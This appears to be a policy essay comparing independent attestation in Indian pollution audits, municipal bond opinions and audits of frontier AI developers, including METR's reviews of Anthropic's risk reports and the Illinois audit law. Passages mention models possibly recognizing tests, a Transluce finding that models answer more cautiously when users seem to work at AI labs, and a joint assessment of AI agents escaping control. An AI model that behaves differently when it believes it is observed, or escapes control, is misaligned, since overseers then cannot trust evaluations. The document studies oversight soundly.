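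The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The audits led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, but moderate offenders carried on as before, apparently because the board rarely acted on reports of smaller violations. A reading just above a limit led to a closure warning or a power cut in fewer than one case in ten, while a reading more than ten times the limit did so in over seven cases in ten.

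### Which change did the work

The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditor, because every plant under the new rules got the random auditor, the flat fee and the back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still try to please plants that could choose whom to hire next year. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover laboratory costs would still have to invent readings. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee, skip the work and perhaps take a bribe.

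Two results give clues about which changes mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not jump elsewhere. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check at another of their plants, probably because they realized that someone might now check any of their work.

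If anything, these clues suggest that checking mattered more than payment. A flat fee removes a reason to lie, but an auditor also needs a reason to do tedious work properly, and the back-checks supplied one. They were possible because a second team could return to the same drain ten days later. A second lawyer could just as easily reread one bond transcript in five. An outsider could also rerun a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, provided the developer had kept the same version of the model, but nobody could rerun the meeting at which managers decided whether to release it.

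Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other industries or countries. They suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's affairs, as an auditor of a frontier developer surely would. They also recognize that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reputation to lose, but they don't think recent American experience shows that reputation is enough.

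Some of the plant-paid auditors were good. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by the same economists, found that the better auditors seemed to earn more and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. The estimates are imprecise but consistent with a market in which a few auditors protect their reputations and some clients pay extra for the protection this gives them, much as a municipal issuer pays for a recognized law firm. But the good auditors had not driven out the bad ones, perhaps because most plants had no buyer to satisfy. An underwriter can refuse to buy the bonds, but the board was required to receive the reports whether or not it believed them.

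### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it did not begin until January 2015 because the High Court, which had created the old system, had to agree. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the board would assign auditors at random and have someone double-check their work. Software now makes the assignments, so that neither plants nor officials can choose the auditor.

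Gujarat did not introduce double-checking in the form that the economists had tested. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organization that helped to fund the experiment, reports that officials were still reviewing the audit reports and had not begun sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have been the obstacle. Since back-checks may have caused much of the improvement in the experiment, the 80 percent figure is not a safe estimate for the whole state. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives new measurements of auditors' accuracy since 2015.

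Under the statewide scheme, the plants also went back to paying for audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. Texas bond issuers are in the same position when they pay the attorney general for a review. An attester's independence may therefore depend less on who pays than on whether the payer can withhold the fee or take it to another attester. Proposals to change who pays AI auditors would need to address both possibilities.

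Other states were slower. An order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) excused medium-risk plants from routine inspection if they submitted an audit by an auditor whom the board would choose at random and pay. Larger plants would owe the board 25,000 rupees a year for the audit. According to 3ie, Odisha had not put any change into practice by 2019, and neither had Andhra Pradesh, which had sent a delegation to study Gujarat's model.

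Random assignment became national policy on August 29, 2025, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued its Environment Audit Rules. The rules forbid auditors to audit their own work, including any environmental impact assessment they prepared for the same project. Bond counsel, who routinely give opinions on documents they drafted, could not meet that standard. The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's functions, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

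A public body that chooses the auditor can still have a conflict of interest. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that several state boards earn most of their revenue by issuing permits, so they have a financial interest in keeping industry open.

### Does the choice of bond counsel matter to investors?

In 1988 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey tried to sell $100 million of bonds with a legal opinion from its own lawyers alone, which saved it $25,000 in outside counsel's fees. *Effect Of Legal Counsel Activity On The Cost Of Municipal Bond Offerings*, by Roden, Poe and Braswell, describes the case and is apparently the only published study that connects bond counsel's identity to what issuers pay. The fee was 0.025% of the amount borrowed, so outside counsel would have paid for itself by lowering the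 interest rate even a few thousandths of a percentage point over the life of the bonds.

Roden and colleagues collected 340 Texas bond offerings from the first half of 1995, 187 of which had usable interest costs. They checked whether the bond counsel appeared in the *Bond Buyer*'s ranking of the country's 35 busiest firms, and controlled for the bond's rating, size, maturity and other features. Issuers with busier counsel paid slightly less interest. A one-standard-deviation rise in counsel's rank was associated with a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations in interest cost, or roughly 0.06 to 0.08 percentage points. The result was barely statistically significant.

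Even that small effect is hard to interpret. The ranking is based on the dollar value of bonds, and a firm might be busy because it will approve almost anything. The study acknowledges this and draws no conclusions about reputation. Larger and more sophisticated issuers may also choose busier firms and borrow more cheaply for other reasons. And counsel's identity may matter least in Texas, because the attorney general also reviews bonds there.

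The same study found much higher interest costs on the 23 offerings in which the issuer had hired a separate lawyer to represent it. Roden and colleagues think investors saw this as a bad sign. It is at least as likely that issuers hired extra lawyers for difficult deals. Either way, the finding is weak evidence about the effect of who pays, since issuers commonly pay bond counsel too.

The closest evidence on a change of rules comes from municipal advisors, who help issuers plan their borrowing. Malakar (2024) studied a federal rule that legally required them to put the issuer's interests first. Bond yields fell by about 9 percent after the rule because underwriters took a smaller cut. Small issuers saw no such gain, and those whose main advisor left the business paid more to borrow. A stronger legal duty can therefore change results without a change of payer, but advisors owe that duty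 to the client who hires them, not to investors.

Nobody appears to have studied the two questions that matter most here: whether the opinions of lawyers on contingent fees differ from those of lawyers who are paid whether or not the bonds close, and whether some firms' bonds fail IRS examinations more often than others'. A researcher would have to allow for how the IRS chooses which bonds to examine, and for settlements like Neshannock's. The data probably exist, since issuers know what they paid their lawyers and on what terms, and the IRS knows which bonds it has examined and who signed the opinions.

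## Voluntary review of AI developers: the 2026 auditing proposal, METR and the White House accord

Too few AI attestations exist yet for anyone to study them the way economists studied Gujarat's pollution audits. Developers have agreed to a few reviews, and there are some plans for improving them. The developer decides whether to give a reviewer access and what to show, and until recently at least one developer could also stop the reviewer from publishing.

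*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest plan. Its more than forty contributors include staff of several organizations that test AI models and of an AI insurance company. Some of these organizations would gain work if developers adopted the plan. This is a reason to read the plan's requirements for auditors closely, but it doesn't discredit the plan, since bond lawyers also wrote the standard for bond opinions.

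Under the proposal, the auditor would use confidential information to verify the company's claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor would also examine the company as a whole, because testing one product in isolation can mislead. For example, a public model may refuse to help with a cyberattack while engineers inside the company use a version without the same safeguards.

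### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AI Assurance Level 1 to 4 by how much confidence they justify. Suppose a developer states that before release it tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons, and that the model stayed below the danger threshold.

At level 1, which the proposal calls the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about one system. An outsider could conclude that the model behaved as the developer said, provided that the company supplied the right model and complete records. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole company. The auditor might interview the people who approved the release and compare their accounts with the minutes. An outsider could then have some confidence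 that the test results influenced the decision.

At level 3 the auditor relies on even fewer assumptions, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. Only then could an outsider be sure that the developer had not substituted a safer model for the test or hidden a second set of results. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier developers in general start at level 1 and that the leading companies aim to reach level 2 soon.

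A bond opinion would rank near the bottom of this scale because counsel takes so many facts from the issuer's certificates. The scale mostly measures how well an audit would withstand a dishonest client, whereas bond counsel mainly guards against legal mistakes by honest clients. An AI developer may be just as honest as a school district, but skeptics cannot read its test logs as they can the district's minutes.

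The grades give readers more information than a clean bond opinion does, but readers need to know more to interpret them. A bond buyer only needs to know whether the opinion is unqualified, while someone reading an AI audit has to know that a level 1 audit could be competent even if the company had lied to the auditor. A developer's marketing department would probably write "independently audited" without giving the level.

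Auditors need more access at higher levels, which could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The Weiss case supports him, because one call to the architect would have taught Weiss more than the school district's list of 33 projects did.

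### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, and would conduct another review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest.

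Bond counsel's opinion speaks as of a single day, but it stays useful for decades because the legal creation of a debt is over once it has happened. A statement that a developer followed its safety framework from January to June would also last, since later events can't make it false. But most people want to know whether a model is safe, and a statement that it is safe can become false later.

Automatic expiry also works poorly when only the developer knows that a finding has lapsed. This would happen if a finding assumed that the developer monitors all internal use of a model, and the developer then exempted one team. The public would go on trusting the finding unless the auditor still had access or the developer had promised to report such changes. Conditions that outsiders can observe, such as the release of a new version, would work better.

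*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an earlier paper led by Aidan Homewood, one of Brundage's co-authors, deals with the narrower and more durable kind of statement. In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The paper covers practical choices, such as who should do the review, what the reviewer may see and what the public should learn, and offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each. Homewood and colleagues expect the reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders. They also expect them to cost money, create security risks and damage the reputation of companies that do badly, although this last effect is arguably the purpose of a review.

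### Who would pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of "auditee pays" and the alternatives to it. They call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not settle on one. None of their eight recommended next steps would change who pays the auditor, though they ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

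Others could pay the auditor, but each option has a drawback. A central fund could assign the auditor at random and pay a fixed fee, much as the economists did in Gujarat, but random assignment would achieve little if only two or three firms could do the work. An insurer that covered a developer's liability would want a strict audit because it would pay for accidents, but it would care only about losses up to the policy limit. A government could pay from taxes, which would leave the auditor's budget to politicians. If donors paid, the auditor wouldn't depend on a fee from the developer but would still need its permission.

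The plan's other safeguards would limit a paying client's influence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favorable auditor and would stop it from bargaining over what the auditor may see or publish. But a developer that still chose among several auditors could pick the most lenient, so standard terms would not fully answer a threat like the one Weiss heard from his banker friend, who said he could get the opinion elsewhere.

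A government-approved "auditor of auditors" would help more. Brundage and colleagues would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed US companies. It could hold bad auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. Bond counsel has never had such an inspector. If the inspectors repeated some of the audit work, they would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat, which may have mattered more than changing who paid the auditors.

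Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, includes disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure is easy and lets readers give less weight to what a conflicted reviewer tells them, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A reader who learns that a reviewer is friendly with the developer's staff still has to guess how much that matters.

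### What METR agreed to review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's case that its Claude models are safe. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks these models pose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The section bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not outside attestation because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

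These claims are much harder to attest than those in a bond opinion, where a court can determine, for example, whether a board had a quorum. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science is ready to support them. Companies do not make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies much more to claims about risk than to claims about conduct.

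The third claim in Anthropic's report, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely", is hard to review. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training processes it used and its alignment tests. Two of these arguments conclude only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely". The four together may justify the stronger claim, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

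Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Start with even odds that a model is misaligned, and suppose that each argument cuts the odds to a third. If the four arguments are independent, the odds fall to

(1/3)⁴ = 1/81,

a probability of about 1.2 percent. Now suppose that all four depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. If it doesn't, they fail together, and in the worst case they are worth no more than one argument. The odds are then 1/3 and the probability is 25 percent. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

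Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusions, but they did not inspect the company's records to check whether the report was accurate or complete. This puts the review at level 1 at most on Brundage's scale.

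METR is funded by donations, and its policy has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. However, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

### Right answer, inadequate evidence

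Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

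In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

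In both reviews, METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with the argument for it, and the disagreement is the more useful part. If low capability is the main reason the models are safe, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. A bond-style letter that reported only METR's agreement would have been accurate but would have left this out. METR also could not have given an unqualified opinion, because a best guess falls well short of being "firmly convinced". Bond buyers would have treated METR's actual text as a failed opinion, but it is more informative than a clean opinion for anyone trying to understand the risk.

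The October review also came too late to stop anything. METR published it about three months after the date of the risks it assessed, and Anthropic did not need METR's approval to use or release a model. Bond counsel delivers its opinion at the closing, when the underwriter can still refuse to buy the bonds, but nobody had a similar power here. Brundage and colleagues hope that government purchasers will start to require audits and that insurers will give developers a reason to seek them, which would at least give someone the power to refuse to proceed.

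### More access, more redactions

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into the company's offices with company equipment and could use its internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

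The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding is closer to compliance attestation than most of what METR has published, because a threshold is a stated standard that a company can meet or miss. However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, and the August report had also updated its threshold for the automation of AI research. A developer that sets its own standards can change them, so an auditor has to say which version it used.

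The second publication that day shows that deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing secrets that might help its competitors move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who worries about a race between developers, but it could be used to justify redacting almost anything interesting.

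Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, even though it had a veto, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, when it had none. METR had seen only one document in October and far more that a competitor would want in November, so the removals don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. Better access gives a reviewer better grounds for a conclusion, but the public may be able to check less of it, at least when the developer decides what stays secret.

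METR did secure the valuable right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of METR's assessment therefore know roughly how much to take on trust, but they cannot hire a second expert to look at the same evidence, whereas a skeptical bond buyer can usually ask another lawyer to read the transcript.

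Redaction also worries the critics Krywko interviewed. Amodei had said Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, replied that decisions about redaction would be political and commercial, not technical. A neutral person with access to the material could settle such disputes. Without one, the developer decides what counts as sensitive, and the reviewer can only tell readers that something is missing.

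An evaluator who works through an employee's account may see slightly better behavior than the public does. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

### Dependence without a fee

METR's reviews avoid the usual conflict of interest, in which a reviewer wants to please the client who pays it, but METR depends on developers for access. It can study a frontier developer's internal use of AI only with that developer's permission, and much of its reports' value to readers and donors comes from this access. A bond lawyer dropped by one school district can work for another, but if Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would lose the subject of its research, and only a few other companies could offer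 a substitute.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Chiodo and Edwards expect that giving auditors desks inside the company would make this problem worse. Chiodo imagines the auditors enjoying Friday drinks with the staff and then finding it hard to criticize their friends.

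Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the ownership and financial criteria comfortably. Its operational independence is doubtful because its team uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, although it is hard to see how anyone could examine a developer closely without them.

METR's published work suggests that it is a candid and independent reviewer. It found a counting error in May, called the misalignment evidence far from adequate in October and questioned a threshold in November. But this evidence comes only from reviews that reached the public. While Anthropic held a veto, outsiders could not have known whether a missing review had been blocked or had never been planned. Removing the veto therefore mattered, even though Anthropic apparently did not use it on the October review.

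Anthropic also depends on METR, because it announced the arrangement with some fanfare and would embarrass itself by ending it soon after a harsh report. It could more easily reduce METR's access by inviting it to fewer meetings or answering its questions more slowly, and outsiders might not notice. A fixed term and a published list of what the reviewer is entitled to see would make this harder.

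Involving several developers at once would also help. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents inside the companies escaping control. A reviewer with four participants can more easily risk offending one of them, and a company that pulls out of a joint exercise has to explain why its competitors stayed.

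METR risks little beyond its reputation if it is wrong. It has no license to lose, and a person injured by an AI model would find it even harder than a bondholder to show reliance on its report. METR does at least show its reasoning where it can, so other researchers can criticize it.

### Six companies promise to hire an auditor

The White House brought more developers into voluntary review in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

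The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft" to what remains a nonbinding accord.

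Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance.

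The promise to hire an auditor is very short. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House's statement that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If a school district promised to "hire a lawyer to monitor bond quality" by the end of the year, investors would learn almost nothing, because they would want to know what the lawyer would sign, by what standard and before which event.

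The published commitments leave the equivalent questions about AI open. "Model safety" could mean all the risks in Brundage's plan or only the one described elsewhere in the statement, that models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies have not agreed on a standard for the auditors to apply, and their own minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after they hire the auditors. The auditors do not have to publish a report. They also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a company could keep this promise by signing a contract on December 31.

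The accord is also vague about independence. In October Anthropic described it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". In the December wording quoted by Reuters, the auditor is only "external", and "independent" applies to the board committee. This may be loose drafting, but "external" excludes only the company's own staff, so a consultancy that earned most of its income from the developer would qualify. It is also unclear whether METR would count for Anthropic, since METR is external but does not say that it is an auditor or that it was hired.

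The accord also assigns the external auditor to monitor model safety and the board committee to review whether the company has complied with the accord. The committee's involvement is useful because directors can force changes that an outsider can only recommend. But the committee is part of the company, so its finding of compliance is not an independent attestation.

The earlier arithmetic about shaded bond opinions gives a rough idea of the pressure on these auditors. Suppose one firm audits all six companies for equal fees and would lose half of its other clients if they learned of a shaded opinion. On fees alone, shading would pay whenever the chance of discovery was below 40 percent. For a bond firm with 200 clients, the threshold is about 1 percent.

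The auditor could lose fewer than half of its other clients. Bond issuers leave a discredited law firm because underwriters will no longer accept its opinions, but nobody has to accept an AI auditor's report before a developer releases a model. If the auditor lost only one of its other five clients after being exposed, the threshold would be 100 percent, so shading would be profitable unless discovery were certain. The auditor's honesty, its other business and its fear of lawsuits would discourage shading, but under the accord its clients would have little reason to punish it for shading.

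## Illinois: an annual audit by an auditor the developer retains

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and sign a report on the result. The House passed the act 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk SLG. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

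The act covers much the same companies as California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but companies don't have to follow a framework or have an audit until a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

### What the auditor has to check

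The statute requires an audit of the developer's compliance with "this Section", which is Section 10. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reads it the same way, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act. Section 10 makes the developer publish and follow its framework, report on each new model before or at release, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

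The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor will at least see whether the developer followed its own procedure. But a developer could follow a slow procedure and still miss the state's deadline. The omission of incident reporting from the Illinois audit may be a drafting mistake, because Section 17 lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule only if that rule requires independent audits that cover incident reporting.

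In another respect the audit is broader than its supporters say. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls it a modest check of whether a developer follows its own framework, not an evaluation of models or safeguards. That check will make up most of the audit. But Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If a developer says publicly that its model gives little help with biological weapons, the auditor cannot judge whether the statement was reasonable without examining the evidence for it. Judging that evidence involves the same unsettled science that Cotra thought made audits of AI companies premature.

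The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The act does not expressly mention interviews, although it would be hard to assess a company's internal controls without them. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Those limits protect secrets, but they could also leave the auditor with little record of what the report was based on. SEC staff encountered this problem with the Washington power bonds, where they found only a few handwritten notes supporting the lawyers' opinion.

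### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and include any improvements it recommends. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. The report must give the auditor's methods, the kind of information it reviewed, the names of the people who worked on the audit, and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

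The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially". Suppose a developer promised that, before releasing any new model, it would finish testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. In 2028 it released six models and finished the tests on time for five. One auditor might find that the developer substantially complied, with one material deviation, while another might think a single release without finished tests defeats the purpose of the promise. The act also sets no level of confidence like bond counsel's "firmly convinced", so an auditor's signature could mean near certainty or a reasonable guess.

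The required detail makes up for some of this. Both auditors would have to describe the late test if they thought it material, and readers could judge for themselves how much it mattered. Unlike a bond opinion with an exception, an Illinois audit report that lists three deviations doesn't delay anything, and the developer has still met its duty to have an audit. Auditors should therefore find it easier than bond counsel to be candid about small faults.

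Nobody can refuse to proceed because an audit finds a large problem. A developer may release a model before the audit, during it or after a highly critical report. The act does forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, a form that lists the developer's owners, addresses and contact details. Legislators could have made a completed audit a condition too, but they did not.

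### The independence clause

The act protects the auditor's independence mainly through two sentences. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not make the payment or its amount depend on the results.

The first sentence clearly bars the auditor and the developer from owning any part of each other. It refers only to the two organizations. If an engineer on the audit team personally owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the clause does not plainly disqualify the engineer or the firm. An insurer that would have to pay for the developer's accidents might be disqualified, although it would have its own reason to be strict.

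It is less clear whether the auditor may sell the developer other services. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the clause as barring any financial interest except payment for the service. On a strict reading, a large consulting contract would be such an interest. But the act lets the developer compensate an auditor "for its services" without limiting these to the audit, and it does not list forbidden work. A firm could apparently help write a safety framework and then audit compliance with it, a kind of self-review that India's 2025 rules prohibit.

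The second sentence bans the closest equivalent to bond counsel's contingent fee, which is an improvement. But it doesn't cap the fee or set a minimum that would pay for proper work, and it doesn't stop the developer from choosing a different auditor the next year. The act also has no limit on repeat appointments and no rule on dismissing the auditor.

A little arithmetic shows why renewal matters. Suppose an auditor charges F a year and expects another T years of work if its reports are favorable. If it reports a serious breach, there is a chance d that the developer replaces it. The expected cost of reporting the breach is

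d × T × F.

A bond lawyer on a contingent fee who refuses to sign loses F, leaving aside any later work from the same client. The Illinois auditor is under more pressure than the bond lawyer whenever d × T is greater than 1. If the developer is as likely as not to replace the auditor (d = 0.5), and the auditor had hoped for four more years of work (T = 4), the auditor can expect to lose 2F by being honest, twice what the bond lawyer loses.

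A limit on consecutive appointments would help. In Gujarat an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, so T would be 2 after the first audit, 1 after the second and 0 after the third. With d still at one half, the expected cost would fall from F to half of F and then to zero. But auditors would have less experience of the client, and a frontier developer takes longer to understand than a textile plant. Gujarat's auditors also cheated under that limit, so rotation can't be enough alone.

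A developer that expects a bad report could dismiss the auditor before the report is finished and hire another, and the act does not require it to tell the state or the public. If the developer then made false statements about its compliance, the Attorney General could sue over them, but would first have to find out about the dismissal.

No official approves the choice of auditor either. In a committee hearing on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being one. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that amendments a week later clarified who could do the audit. The auditor must now have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Curran's neighbor would probably fail this test, but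 the developer applies it. If the developer chose an unqualified auditor, the Attorney General could argue afterward that it had not had the audit the law requires.

An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required a "reputable third-party auditor". This is similar to the bond market's expectation that bond counsel be recognized, but an AI auditor's reputation would have to satisfy only the developer, at least until customers or insurers began to care about the reports.

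Large developers must already pay the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a proportional share of its costs for administering the act. A similar levy could pay auditors assigned by the agency. Under the present law, developers hire their own auditors.

### One report, from delivery to the files

Suppose the developer with six models receives its audit report on March 3, 2029. The report finds substantial compliance and one material deviation, the late test. The date is plausible because the act requires the developer to retain an auditor annually from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An audit completed in early 2028 would have little to examine, since the duty to follow a framework would have only just begun.

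The developer has until April 2 to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The act doesn't require the auditor to write or approve the summary. The developer could open the summary with "substantial compliance" and mention the late test at the end, but a materially misleading summary would break the law.

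The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For example, it might decide that details of a biological weapons test are dangerous and black out most of the paragraph about a test that was done late. It would have to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allowed.

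The state receives the same redacted version as the public. The agency and the Attorney General may ask for access to the report, but under the act the developer's redactions apply to that access too. As DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might obtain it, because the act exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public records requests. The Attorney General might get one through a lawsuit, but would need a reason to sue without having seen the redacted text.

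The following year's auditor may offer a better check. Section 10 limits redactions, so an auditor reviewing compliance with that section could examine whether the earlier redactions were necessary. That auditor would be entitled to the unredacted report, which the developer must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

If the developer never hires an auditor, fails to publish the report, makes a false statement about its compliance or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. The most the state can ask for is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for most of the companies concerned.

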